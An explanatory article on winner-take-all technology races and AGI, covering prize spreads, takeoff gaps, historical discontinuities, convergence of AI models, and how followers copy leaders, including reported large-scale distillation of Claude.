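# Winner-take-all technology races: when one developer captures the payoff, and what that requires

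## What it means for a technology race to have one winner

A winner-take-all technology race is a contest in which several developers pursue the same technology and the first to succeed gets nearly all of the payoff. Patents can create such a race, since the law lets one inventor exclude the rest. People have also described the development of the atomic bomb, search engines and now artificial intelligence (AI) this way. In AI, the goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most or all of the mental work that people do. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the prospect of an all-out race between states to the expectation that whichever state builds AGI first will hold an overwhelming and lasting advantage. That expectation may be right, but it depends on several claims about the technology,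 the rivals and the prize, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

Calling a contest a race does not imply that it has only one winner. A race is any contest in which several developers pursue the same technology and gain more by reaching it earlier, and the definition doesn't specify how much more. Some writers are stricter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reserve the word for contests with a clearly defined goal state (countries compete over economic output, but "there is no GDP race"). Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted by Sam Roggeveen in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, doubts that AI has a clear end point. Wang may well be right, but whether there is a finish line is a question of fact that the definition of a race should leave open.

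A race is winner-take-all when a loser's payoff, L, is close to zero and the winner's payoff, V, is not. The difference between them, V − L, is the prize spread.

Take two evenly matched developers and a V of 100. If L = 0, each can expect 50 on average. If L = 80, or 0.8V, each can expect 90. In general, a developer with probability p of winning expects

pV + (1 − p)L = L + p(V − L),

so it can count on L whatever happens, and only the spread is at stake. Suppose that a crash programme would raise one developer's chance from 50 to 60 percent. The programme is worth 10 to that developer when L = 0, and 2 when L = 80. At a cost of 5 it pays for itself if losing brings nothing, and wastes money if losing brings 80. Now suppose instead that merely competing costs 60, and that bystanders get nothing. Against an equal rival, a developer should stay out when L = 0 and come in when L = 80. Lazear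 and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, derived both results for employees who compete for promotion: the spread governs how hard the contestants try, and the level of the prizes affects only whether they enter.

In some races, the loser's payoff L is about 0.8V. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied races to publish first in structural biology, where a public archive called the Protein Data Bank let them identify the losers as well as the winners. The study covered more than 1,600 races between 1999 and 2017, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), and losing lowered the chance of publishing at all by only 2.6 percent. Losing lowered the chance of appearing in a top-ten journal by almost a fifth, but losers still received 79 percent as many citations as winners.

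L can also be negative. A government that expects a victorious rival to subjugate it might put L at −200. The spread is then 300, three times what the government would gain by winning. Much of the case for racing to AGI rests more on fear of a rival's victory than on hope of one's own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that losing is far less frightening if AI doesn't enable the winner to dominate the loser, who may catch up later.

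Formal models of AI races use the same two quantities under other letters. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) call them A and B in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND. B is what the losing country gets through diffusion, the spread of a technology from its developer to others by sale, publication, copying, staff moves or theft. They assume B is above zero, so their race approaches a strictly winner-take-all one only as B approaches zero.

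### Winner-take-all, zero-sum and high stakes

In a winner-take-all race, one developer gets the payoff. In a zero-sum race, the total payoff is fixed, so one party's gain is exactly the others' loss. Calling a race high-stakes means only that its outcome matters a great deal, possibly to people who are not in the race. People arguing about technology races often shift from one of these claims to another, and the shift is easy to miss even when the argument is written in equations.

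In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the developer that deploys AGI first gets a fraction 1 − S of the technology's value, where S is the follower's market share. The paper predicts that S will be near zero. If S is 0.4, the race is no longer winner-take-all, but the developers are still dividing a fixed sum (disaster aside), because the leader forgoes whatever the follower sells. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the winning country 1 and the losing country 1 − W, where W is the "winner's advantage" and runs from 0 to 1. The total is therefore 2 − W. As W shrinks, the loser gains and the winner gives up nothing, which is a reasonable way to describe a cure for a disease that works equally well in both countries. If W is 0.2, for example, the loser gets 80% of what the winner gets. Both S and W measure how far a race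 is from winner-take-all, but the loser's gain reduces the winner's payoff only in the model that uses S. Saying that AI will increase the total value therefore doesn't answer someone who fears a winner-take-all race.

Roussel and colleagues model the cost of losing control of a superintelligent AI separately from the prize. Both countries bear that cost, whoever built the system, and it can exceed anything a winner stands to gain. Raising it makes the race more dangerous without changing how the prize is divided. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, likewise models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize but share a hazard that would wipe out every laboratory's stake.

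Races at the opposite extreme are almost perfectly winner-take-all, but each one hardly matters. When the price of a share index jumps in Chicago, traders rush to buy a matching security in New York before its price catches up. The exchange processes messages one by one, so only the first to arrive counts. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) found about one such race a minute for each large British stock they examined. The races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the average race was worth about half a tick, which is the smallest amount by which a price can move. Together, such races are worth something like $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets.

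These races also leave the racers worse off. In 2010 a company called Spread Networks finished a cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million, which cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links then cut it to 8.5 and made the cable obsolete. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) followed one pair of securities from 2005 to 2011. The median life of a profitable price gap between the two securities fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, while the median profit per unit traded hardly changed, so the spending had raised the speed needed to win without enlarging the prize. In their model, every trader would do better if all could commit to buying no extra speed, but each gains by breaking such a pact, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. For example, if two traders each spend 40 to compete for a prize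 of 100, they net 10 apiece on average, compared with 50 if neither had spent anything. Ordinary investors eventually pay for this spending through a wider gap between buying and selling prices.

A scientific race can be winner-take-all in credit but not in knowledge. Under the priority rule, which Scientific American describes as winner-take-all, credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it public first. But the knowledge itself is a public good, so a laboratory that loses the race can, like everyone else, build on the result as soon as it is public. If the rule held strictly, L would be zero in credit and nearly equal to V in knowledge. In practice, losers receive some credit, as citation counts in structural biology show.

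### Three prizes and three kinds of winner

The same question arises for any technology with more than one use. A developer may want profit, its government more weight in the world economy, and its generals power over rivals, and each goal has its own V and L.

When winning is defined in terms of power, the usual reference point is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage". His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines this as technological and other superiority large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination", and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adopt the same definition. The standard is very high, and an actor that could destroy its rivals but would perish in the attempt does not meet it. Whether an actor meets this standard also depends on circumstances. A technology that would have sufficed to dominate the world in the year 1000 might be inadequate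 today, as the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes.

A newer term applies to economic power. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, starts from the first-mover advantage, which is a temporary head start. A decisive economic advantage exists when a head start reinforces itself, so that the gaps in productivity and income keep widening until no policy available to the follower could restore the balance in any period that matters, barring a large outside shock. Sytsma's term therefore describes a process, whereas Bostrom's describes a position. The follower doesn't have to grow poorer. A country whose income doubles while its rival's grows tenfold is twice as rich as it was but has fallen far behind. Sytsma also cautions that the capacity to dominate is distinct from the intention to do so, which applies equally to Bostrom's concept.

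We can infer little about one prize from evidence about another. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and appeared to match the best American systems, many observers concluded that no lead in AI could last. According to RAND's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, however, convergence in what the best models can do and convergence in economic outcomes "are different things". Similarly, a firm might take nearly all the profit in its market without giving anybody power.

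It also matters whether the winner is a laboratory or firm, a country, or a coalition of countries. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online discussion of Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) allowed that the United States might have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs, but thought that a small group within the country could hardly have done so. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calculated that a project with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times more productive would still account for only a modest fraction of world output. At 1,000 times, it would be smaller than the world's armed forces. A firm with a hundred billion dollars to spend would need only a hundredth of the productivity gain to reach the same size, so this part of the argument weakens as AI companies grow. Christiano also thought that an economically dominant firm, whatever its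 size, is much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize everyone else's, in which case the state that confiscates them may be the winner.

A country can lead a field in which none of its firms earns much, because competition among them erodes their profits. A coalition can hold a lead that no member has alone, but its members must divide the prize, and a junior partner's share may be close to L.

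### What a single-winner outcome needs

Suppose that one developer does arrive first. Several further things must be true before the others get nothing.

For a race to have one winner, there must be a real gap between the leader and the follower. The clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current position, and the capability lead is how much more the leader's technology can do at the same moment. A one-year lead may mean a small difference in capability if the technology is moving slowly and a vast one if it is moving fast. It is not obvious that a small capability lead is enough to win. Advocates of racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum read them, seem to imagine a level of AI capability that gives a decisive strategic advantage over anyone with weaker AI, even AI just one level below. If levels are numbered from 1 upwards, level 30 would plausibly dominate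 level 15, but it does not follow that any level dominates the one just below it, and a leader may never be more than a step or two ahead.

For one developer to win, followers must be unable to copy its technology in time. In AI, they can steal a model or use distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of the stronger one. The lead must also last or grow. The main reason to expect an AI lead to grow is research feedback, in which a better technology speeds up the research that improves it. The strong form of this feedback is called an intelligence explosion. The leader also needs a way to turn its lead into profit or power, and must keep control of what it has built. Finally, rivals must be unable to respond by other means, since a country that cannot match a technology may still be able to sabotage it or bomb the data centre.

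How demanding each condition is depends on the prize.

| Condition | Profit in a market | Weight in the world economy | Power over rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real gap | Can be small, if buyers all choose the best product | Can start small, if it feeds on itself | Large, or across a threshold that matters militarily |
| Followers cannot copy in time | For as long as the profits are to last | Copying must be too slow to offset the leader's growth | Until the leader has acted |
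| A lead that lasts or grows | Must last, need not grow | Must grow, for a decisive advantage | May be brief, if the leader uses it |
| A way to use the lead | Sales at a price well above cost | Adoption across the whole economy | Weapons or other means of coercion |
| Rivals cannot respond | Price cuts, substitutes and regulators all fail | The follower's economic policy fails | Sabotage, attack and nuclear deterrence all fail |

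Profit has the weakest requirements of the three. A drug company with a patent may take the whole market for some years, then lose it to generic makers, and still have won. It does need appropriability, the ability to keep the value of an innovation from passing to imitators, suppliers and customers. A state seeking power can manage with a shorter lead, but its rivals can respond with force. Roggeveen argues that the Second World War would have ended differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the atomic bomb first, but finds it much less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made such a difference in the Cold War.

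Since all the conditions for a given prize must hold together, moderate confidence in each implies much lower confidence in a single winner. Someone who gives the first condition a 70 percent chance, and each later one a 70 percent chance if those before it hold, should give the single-winner outcome a probability of 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent. That is still high enough to worry about if V is enormous. The conditions are also linked, which can raise the figure. Research feedback strong enough to open a wide gap would probably keep it open, and would leave rivals less time to respond. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such strong feedback also makes it more likely that no human actor stays in control of the leading systems, in which case none of the racers has won.

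## The shape of the technology: jumps, thresholds and alternative routes

The size of the gap between the first developer and the second depends partly on the technology. If success depends on one large insight, the runner-up may be years behind, whereas rivals tend to finish close together when the technology takes hundreds of small improvements. It also matters whether the technology becomes useful gradually or only past a sharp threshold, whether several routes lead to the same goal, whether returns diminish near a ceiling, and whether one party can control something that everybody needs.

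### How far behind the second developer is

Suppose that n projects pursue a technology independently, and that each has the same constant chance of success per year, a. The time that a project needs then follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/a. This distribution has an odd property: however long a project has already been running, its expected remaining time is still 1/a. When the first project succeeds, the other n − 1 are therefore no nearer to success than on the day they began. Together they succeed at a rate of (n − 1)a per year, so the average wait for the second arrival is

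1/((n − 1)a).

With five projects that would each take five years on average, a is 0.2 and the expected gap is 1/(4 × 0.2), or 1.25 years. With two such projects the expected gap is five years, and with twenty it is about three months. The actual gap can be much longer or shorter. With five projects, it has a 9 percent chance of exceeding three years and a 6 percent chance of being shorter than a month.

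The formula suits a technology that needs one big insight, which might come to anyone on any day. Suppose instead that the technology takes 25 steps, each following the same rule but averaging a fifth of a year. A project still takes five years on average, but good and bad luck partly cancel out across the steps, so the expected gap between the first and second of five projects to finish falls to about seven months. With 100 steps, it falls to under four months. Developers therefore tend to stay close together when a technology needs many small advances, even if they share nothing.

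Shared knowledge narrows the gap between projects further, in two ways that secrecy would prevent. If the projects publish the first 20 of the 25 steps as they find them, all five start the last five steps together, and the expected gap is under three months. A success also shows the other projects that the technology is possible, and often which approach worked. If this doubles the followers' chances in the single-insight case, it halves the expected gap to seven and a half months.

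Control over an input widens the expected gap by reducing n. If only two of the five projects can get enough enriched uranium, or enough advanced chips, the expected gap is five years instead of 1.25. If only one project can, the formula gives no finite answer, because no other project can arrive until it obtains the input or finds a way to do without it. An alternative route raises n by letting in projects that the first route shuts out.

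### How often inventors arrive together

The historical record suggests that more than one person or team usually arrives at an invention independently. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton (1961), in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, examined 264 such cases, of which 179 had two independent discoverers, 51 had three, and the rest had more. Merton suspected that many apparently solitary discoveries belong on the list too, because other people were close to the same result and gave up when they heard the news. The legal scholar Mark Lemley (2012), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, reviewed the histories of famous inventions and concluded that two or more teams had reached almost all of them at nearly the same time. In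 1876, for example, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day. The exceptions Lemley found were often inventions made by accident.

These lists are weaker evidence for small gaps than they look. Ogburn, Thomas and Merton collected only cases of multiple discovery, so we cannot work out from their totals what fraction of all inventions had a close second. The discoveries also fell within a year of each other in only about a fifth of Merton's cases, and were at least ten years apart in about a third. A ten-year lead would be long enough to win most of the prizes people race for. But someone who rediscovers a thing ten years later has presumably not heard of the first discovery, which seems much less likely among rivals who watch each other closely.

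AI provided a new case in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models "in recent months", each had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which online security relies. Because these flaws are mathematical, they were there from the start, and anyone could have found them earlier. The timing suggests that the two companies' models became capable of finding them at about the same time. The companies did not specify whether they had found the same weaknesses, and they are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so the gap might be days or months. Two laboratories that draw on the same published research are also not independent in the formula's sense, which is a reason to expect them to make discoveries at about the same time.

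### Takeoffs and lumps

A few months' lead is worth more when the technology is moving fast, so in *Superintelligence* Nick Bostrom compares the usual gap between competing projects with the length of the "takeoff", in which machine intelligence goes from roughly the human level to far beyond it. In the historical examples that Katja Grace summarises from the book, the gap was a few months to a few years. *Superintelligence 6* sets out Bostrom's three categories of takeoff: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes, hours or days).

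Under the gap formula, the chance that the leader completes a takeoff lasting T years before anyone else begins one is e^(−(n − 1)aT). For the five projects above, that is 98 percent if the takeoff lasts a week, 45 percent if it lasts a year, and about 1 in 3,000 if it lasts ten years. Bostrom adds that the leader may keep its advantage even if a second takeoff begins before the first ends. If progress accelerates during a takeoff, a project that starts slightly later can still be far behind when the leader finishes. Whether AI progress would accelerate like this depends on research feedback.

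The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one AI project could take off alone. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) reproduces his description of the scenario, in which a small team with resources that are tiny on a global scale finds one big innovation in AI software architecture and pulls away from everyone else. Hanson objects that innovation is rarely so "lumpy". In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he interprets the research on innovation as showing that most of it consists of many small advances, with occasional bigger ones. He also worked in AI for nine years, and Katja Grace quotes him as saying that he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices.

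That experience ended in the early 1990s, long before the invention of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The transformer did make a huge difference, but Google researchers published it in 2017 and the whole field adopted it, so no single developer pulled far ahead because of it. A big insight gives its discoverer a big lead only if the discoverer keeps it secret or others are slow to use it.

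Hanson has also argued from citations, a measure of a paper's influence. If progress in one field were unusually lumpy, a few of its papers should have far more citations than the rest, but the distribution of citations has much the same shape in every academic field. This is weak evidence, as Hanson partly concedes. If a paper's citations depend on its rank within its own field, every field will show the same distribution, however large its biggest advances are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI progress to be lumpy, pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that discarded all human knowledge of the board game Go and surpassed its predecessors. Hanson answered that one large advance should change our estimate of how often such advances occur only slightly, as one large earthquake does for earthquakes. Two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

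A project that can use everything others publish while publishing nothing itself has the world's innovations plus its own, and the size of its lead depends on what it has kept secret. It can therefore lead without out-innovating the rest of the world combined, which answers a related objection that no project could do so. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo reports hearing this objection often, usually along with a prediction that AI will spread among many projects as the Industrial Revolution did.

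Small innovations can also produce sudden jumps. Many improvements to a bomb may leave its explosive yield at zero until the last one makes it work. Yudkowsky suspects that general intelligence has a threshold of this kind, since humans can do so much more than chimpanzees despite sharing 95 percent of their DNA. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his description of a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added".

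### Jumps in past technologies

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 38 technological trends that AI Impacts examined for such jumps, including the height of buildings, the price of books and the strength of chess programs. The researchers extended each trend from its past, as a straight line or an exponential curve, and measured a jump by how many years of progress at the old rate it delivered at once. A jump counted as large if it exceeded 100 years, and as robust if Grace judged that it clearly fell outside any plausible continuation of the trend. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, the purpose was to find a baseline for expectations about AI, which evidence specific to AI could then shift.

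Ten events passed both tests, among them the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. At least one large, robust jump appeared in 32 percent of the trends, and such jumps accounted for 14 percent of progress in the average trend. The 32 percent figure is at best an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers chose many of the trends because someone suspected a jump. A given trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of a large jump in any one year. Hanson is therefore right that jumps are rare, but they are still common enough that a careful government would take them into account.

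Many of the jumps were also in features that few people were trying to maximise. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of any size, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and ran at a loss for years until its owners sold it to lay cables. Even nuclear weapons jumped on some measures and not on others. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, but Grace found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. The atomic bomb therefore gave an air force a great advantage, but would have been of little use to someone who wanted to blast a canal more cheaply.

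Thresholds explain several of the largest jumps. Aeroplanes improved steadily after 1903, but none could set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown did so in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the fastest liner, and the record reflected years of gradual improvement in aeroplanes all at once. No shipbuilder could have matched that speed by improving liners, which shows how a new route can destroy an existing lead. Missiles followed the same pattern. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so to cross an ocean it must be going very fast when its engines stop. The first one with enough range was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin, and Grace points out that anyone who had followed the progress of rockets could have predicted this.

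When several developers are approaching the same threshold, however, the first to cross it can make a century's progress at the old rate in a day and still be only a year or two ahead of the runner-up. The Soviet Union first flew an intercontinental missile successfully in August 1957, and the United States flew its Atlas missile over its full range about 15 months later. In 1919, several other crews were preparing to fly the Atlantic. The gap was longer for the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union tested in 1949, four years after the United States. Even a short lead may be enough if the prize requires only a brief period alone.

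Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 did so at the same time as a jump. If progress speeds up after a threshold, the leader's capability lead widens. The study contains little direct evidence about AI. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a result four years ahead of trend stood out, and AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Both cases predate large language models.

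### Diminishing returns and the "meek models" argument

A technology with a ceiling should bring its developers together, because the leader slows down as it approaches the limit and the followers keep coming. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, apply this idea to AI. Their starting point is a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. As the amount of computation used in training, C, increases, the loss falls according to

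L = AC^(−α) + L₀,

where L₀ is a floor that no amount of computing power can get below, A is a constant and α is about 0.155. Doubling the computation removes only about a tenth of the loss that remains above the floor.

Now take two developers who each begin with a training budget of $1,000. The "meek" developer never increases it, and the other multiplies it by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from better chips, which multiply the computation a dollar buys by g_h = 1.4 a year, and from better algorithms, which multiply the value of that computation by g_a = 2.8. If g_i is the growth in the big spender's budget and C₀ is what $1,000 bought at the start, the difference in loss after t years is

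A[(g_h g_a)^t C₀]^(−α) − A[(g_h g_a g_i)^t C₀]^(−α).

Both terms shrink towards zero, so the difference between them must eventually shrink too. It widens at first, peaks after a little over three years and then narrows. After ten years the big spender's budget is about $340 million, against the meek developer's $1,000, and the difference in loss is less than half its peak. With an older and lower estimate of α, the peak comes after about ten years.

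The argument assumes that followers also benefit from progress in chips and algorithms. If leaders keep their best algorithms secret, convergence takes longer but still happens eventually, as long as some progress is shared. Gundlach and colleagues found only mixed support for convergence in the data. On the MMLU-Pro test, cheap commercial models had closed much of the gap with the best models, but when the researchers compared models by size instead of price, the gap looked constant or even growing. They are unsure whether the argument applies to AI systems that learn from their own output or by trial and error, since those systems aren't limited to predicting a fixed body of human text.

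Even in the model, the leader's capability lead shrinks only when capability is measured by loss, and its lead in time keeps growing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a sequel by the same research group, estimates that a developer with a fixed budget advances at about 0.55 times the leader's pace. After ten years, that developer has reached the point where the leader stood after five and a half, and it needs about eight more years to reach the leader's current position. The capability gap can still shrink because each year of delay comes to represent a smaller difference in loss.

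### Where a small edge is enough

Whether a shrinking difference in loss matters depends on what people want the models to do. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap closes on every measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, because both developers approach the same limit. On a measure without a limit, and with reasonably regular growth, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of computation, which itself grows extremely slowly. If the follower's computation grows as a^t and the leader's as b^t, taking one logarithm gives t log a and t log b, and the difference between them keeps growing. Their ratio is constant, so taking a second logarithm gives a constant difference. The gap therefore stays the same when performance grows as log log C.

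The same two models can therefore perform almost equally well on short tasks and very differently on long ones. Suppose that the leader and a fixed-budget follower were level when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. With the constants from a stylised illustration by Fogelson and colleagues, ten years later the follower's model would succeed at 97 percent of tasks that take a person an hour, and the leader's at more than 99.9 percent. But the longest task that the leader's model could complete half the time would be about 200 times as long as the follower's. A customer with one-hour tasks would have little reason to pay extra for the leader's model, but a customer with a year-long project would have no substitute for it.

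Small differences in accuracy matter more on long tasks because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake in 37 percent of attempts. At 98 percent per step, the figure is 13 percent. Gundlach and colleagues found that the leader's advantage lasted longer when a task required several correct answers in a row. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can manage, but it takes about 90 times as much training computation.

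Some tasks have a fixed threshold, and improvement beyond it hardly matters. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so nobody needs a better chess program for that purpose. The same may be true of some dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. A leader's monopoly on such an ability lasts only until a rival reaches the same threshold. Restricting the rival's supply of chips would delay this but not prevent it, as long as the rival's hardware and algorithms keep improving, even slowly.

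When the prize goes to whoever ranks first, however, the leader can win every time by a margin too small to notice. This can happen when a government awards a contract to the best model, just as it does for the fastest trader on a stock exchange. Narrowing the gap in ability doesn't help the follower unless luck affects the ranking. Researchers have found that in board games such as Hex and Connect Four, playing strength rises as a power of the computation used in training. Strength is defined so that a player twice as strong as its opponent wins two games in three. If the leader's training computation kept growing as a multiple of the follower's, the leader would win nearly every game between them, even after both had become unbeatable by humans. This would last until they played so close to perfectly that extra computation stopped helping.

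## How followers copy a leader, and what slows them

The second developer to reach a technology has usually learned something from the first. In *Imitation Costs and Patents*, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) measured how much this saves, using figures from American firms on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. They counted everything an imitator had to pay for before it could sell its own version, from research and prototypes to the factory. On average, the imitator spent 65 percent as much as the innovator and took 70 percent as long.

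For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation, often because the innovator had specialised know-how that its patents did not reveal. Patents typically raised the cost of imitation by only 11 percent (30 percent for drugs), and rivals had copied about 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years.

Followers sometimes start copying before a product goes on sale. *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (Mansfield, 1985) reports a survey of 100 American firms in 13 industries. Rivals usually knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and they usually knew in detail how it worked within about a year of its development. Suppose a firm needs five years to develop a product, and a rival hears of the project after 18 months, starts at once and takes 70 percent as long. The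 rival needs three and a half years, so both finish at the same time. Real rivals would take longer, because much of the time a copier saves comes from studying the finished product, but a leader still can't count on its whole development time as a lead.

### What each channel gives a follower

At a minimum, a follower learns from the leader that the technology works. It then knows which line of research to fund, but still has to do all of the work itself. Even so, it may not be far behind. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first version of o1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem at length before answering, and kept the details of its training secret. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, several laboratories followed o1 within months,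 and some used several times less computation for training.

A publication can also give followers the method, but they still have to fill in what the paper leaves out, then build and test their own version. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, with only limited public information.

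A rival that takes a leader's product apart still has to work out how to make it. The Soviet Union kept three American B-29 bombers that landed in its Far East after raids in 1944, and Stalin ordered a copy in 1945. Engineers had to measure every part and work out how Soviet factories could make it, and the first copy flew in May 1947, more than four years after the original. An AI developer sometimes spares its rivals this work by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. Anyone with enough chips can run and modify such an "open-weight" model the same day. Training an equally good one from scratch is harder, because the weights don't come with the data or the methods.

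Spies can obtain designs and methods that the leader keeps secret. Stolen designs helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb, though it still had to produce the plutonium. Someone who stole the weights of a closed AI model would have its full abilities at once if they had the chips to run it. But to keep up, they would have to steal again whenever the leader trained a better model, unless they had also learned how to train one.

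All these channels can fail to transmit tacit know-how, the skills that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied British laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, and the ones that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built one. Hiring such a person is therefore often the quickest way to copy, though the new employer still has to supply the money and equipment and rebuild whatever the employee had to leave behind.

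### Britain's ban on exporting machines and workers

Britain tried for more than a century to keep its industrial skills and machinery from going abroad. A law of 1718 made it a crime to entice skilled workers abroad, and from 1750 to the 1780s Parliament banned exports of one kind of textile equipment after another. Workers left anyway, including Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in a Derbyshire mill that used Richard Arkwright's spinning machines. He sailed for New York in 1789 without any drawings. A firm in Rhode Island already owned some spinning machines of Arkwright's type but could not get them to work. Slater built new ones from memory, with help from local craftsmen, and they were spinning cotton by December 1790, within a year of his arrival in the state. Two decades later, the Boston merchant Francis Cabot Lowell toured British mills and memorised what he could of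 the power loom. By 1814 he and a mechanic, Paul Moody, had built one in Massachusetts.

The historian David Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, judged Britain's bans on machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers largely ineffective. Smugglers shipped machines in pieces, and customs officers could not detect what workers had memorized. Parliament let skilled workers leave from 1824 and lifted the ban on machinery in 1843. By then Belgium, France and the United States had their own machine-makers, some of them founded by British emigrants, and British firms complained that they were losing customers because of the ban.

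The bans may still have caused some delay. Arkwright patented his spinning frame in 1769, 21 years before Slater's machines started in the United States. But a war and a shortage of capital also held American industry back, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay the bans caused.

### Distillation

A follower that cannot see inside an AI model can still distil it by sending it many prompts and training its own model on the answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges.

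By October 2026 Anthropic's total had grown to at least 44.8 million exchanges, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the US think tank SCSP. Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million of these, made over about six weeks in the spring, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release. These are Anthropic's own counts, and nobody has independently verified them.

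It is less clear how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies, described distillation as the core of their development strategy, and said that it made development significantly faster and cheaper. SCSP, however, acknowledges real advances in Chinese engineering and cautions that test scores cannot separate home-grown progress from gains due to distillation.

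Stopping distillation completely would be difficult. A developer can close fraudulent accounts, but a follower can also buy records of other people's conversations with the model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes such purchases as much harder to prevent.

### Keeping up with a tenth of the computing power

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI asks whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power can make up the difference. Such a developer could invent better methods, copy the leader's methods, or train on the output of the leader's models. These approaches help it catch up only if it benefits from them more than the leader does. If both become twice as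 efficient, the gap between them is still tenfold.

The leader seems to have an advantage in inventing new methods. Researchers need a great deal of computing power to test ideas, and some ideas, including the transformer, save more computation at larger scales. Richer laboratories also pay more: a junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns about twice as much as one at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Scarcity pushes poorer laboratories to be efficient, and DeepSeek has produced some notable methods, but OpenAI and Google developed most of the biggest innovations in language models.

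Copying the leader's methods helps, but it takes time. Even if a follower fully understood a new model on the day of its release, a training run might take three months, and the leader would keep improving its own models in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on the final training of their models, which they would hardly need to do if they could copy everything they needed. Leaders also copy followers, particularly those that publish their work, and researchers move in both directions.

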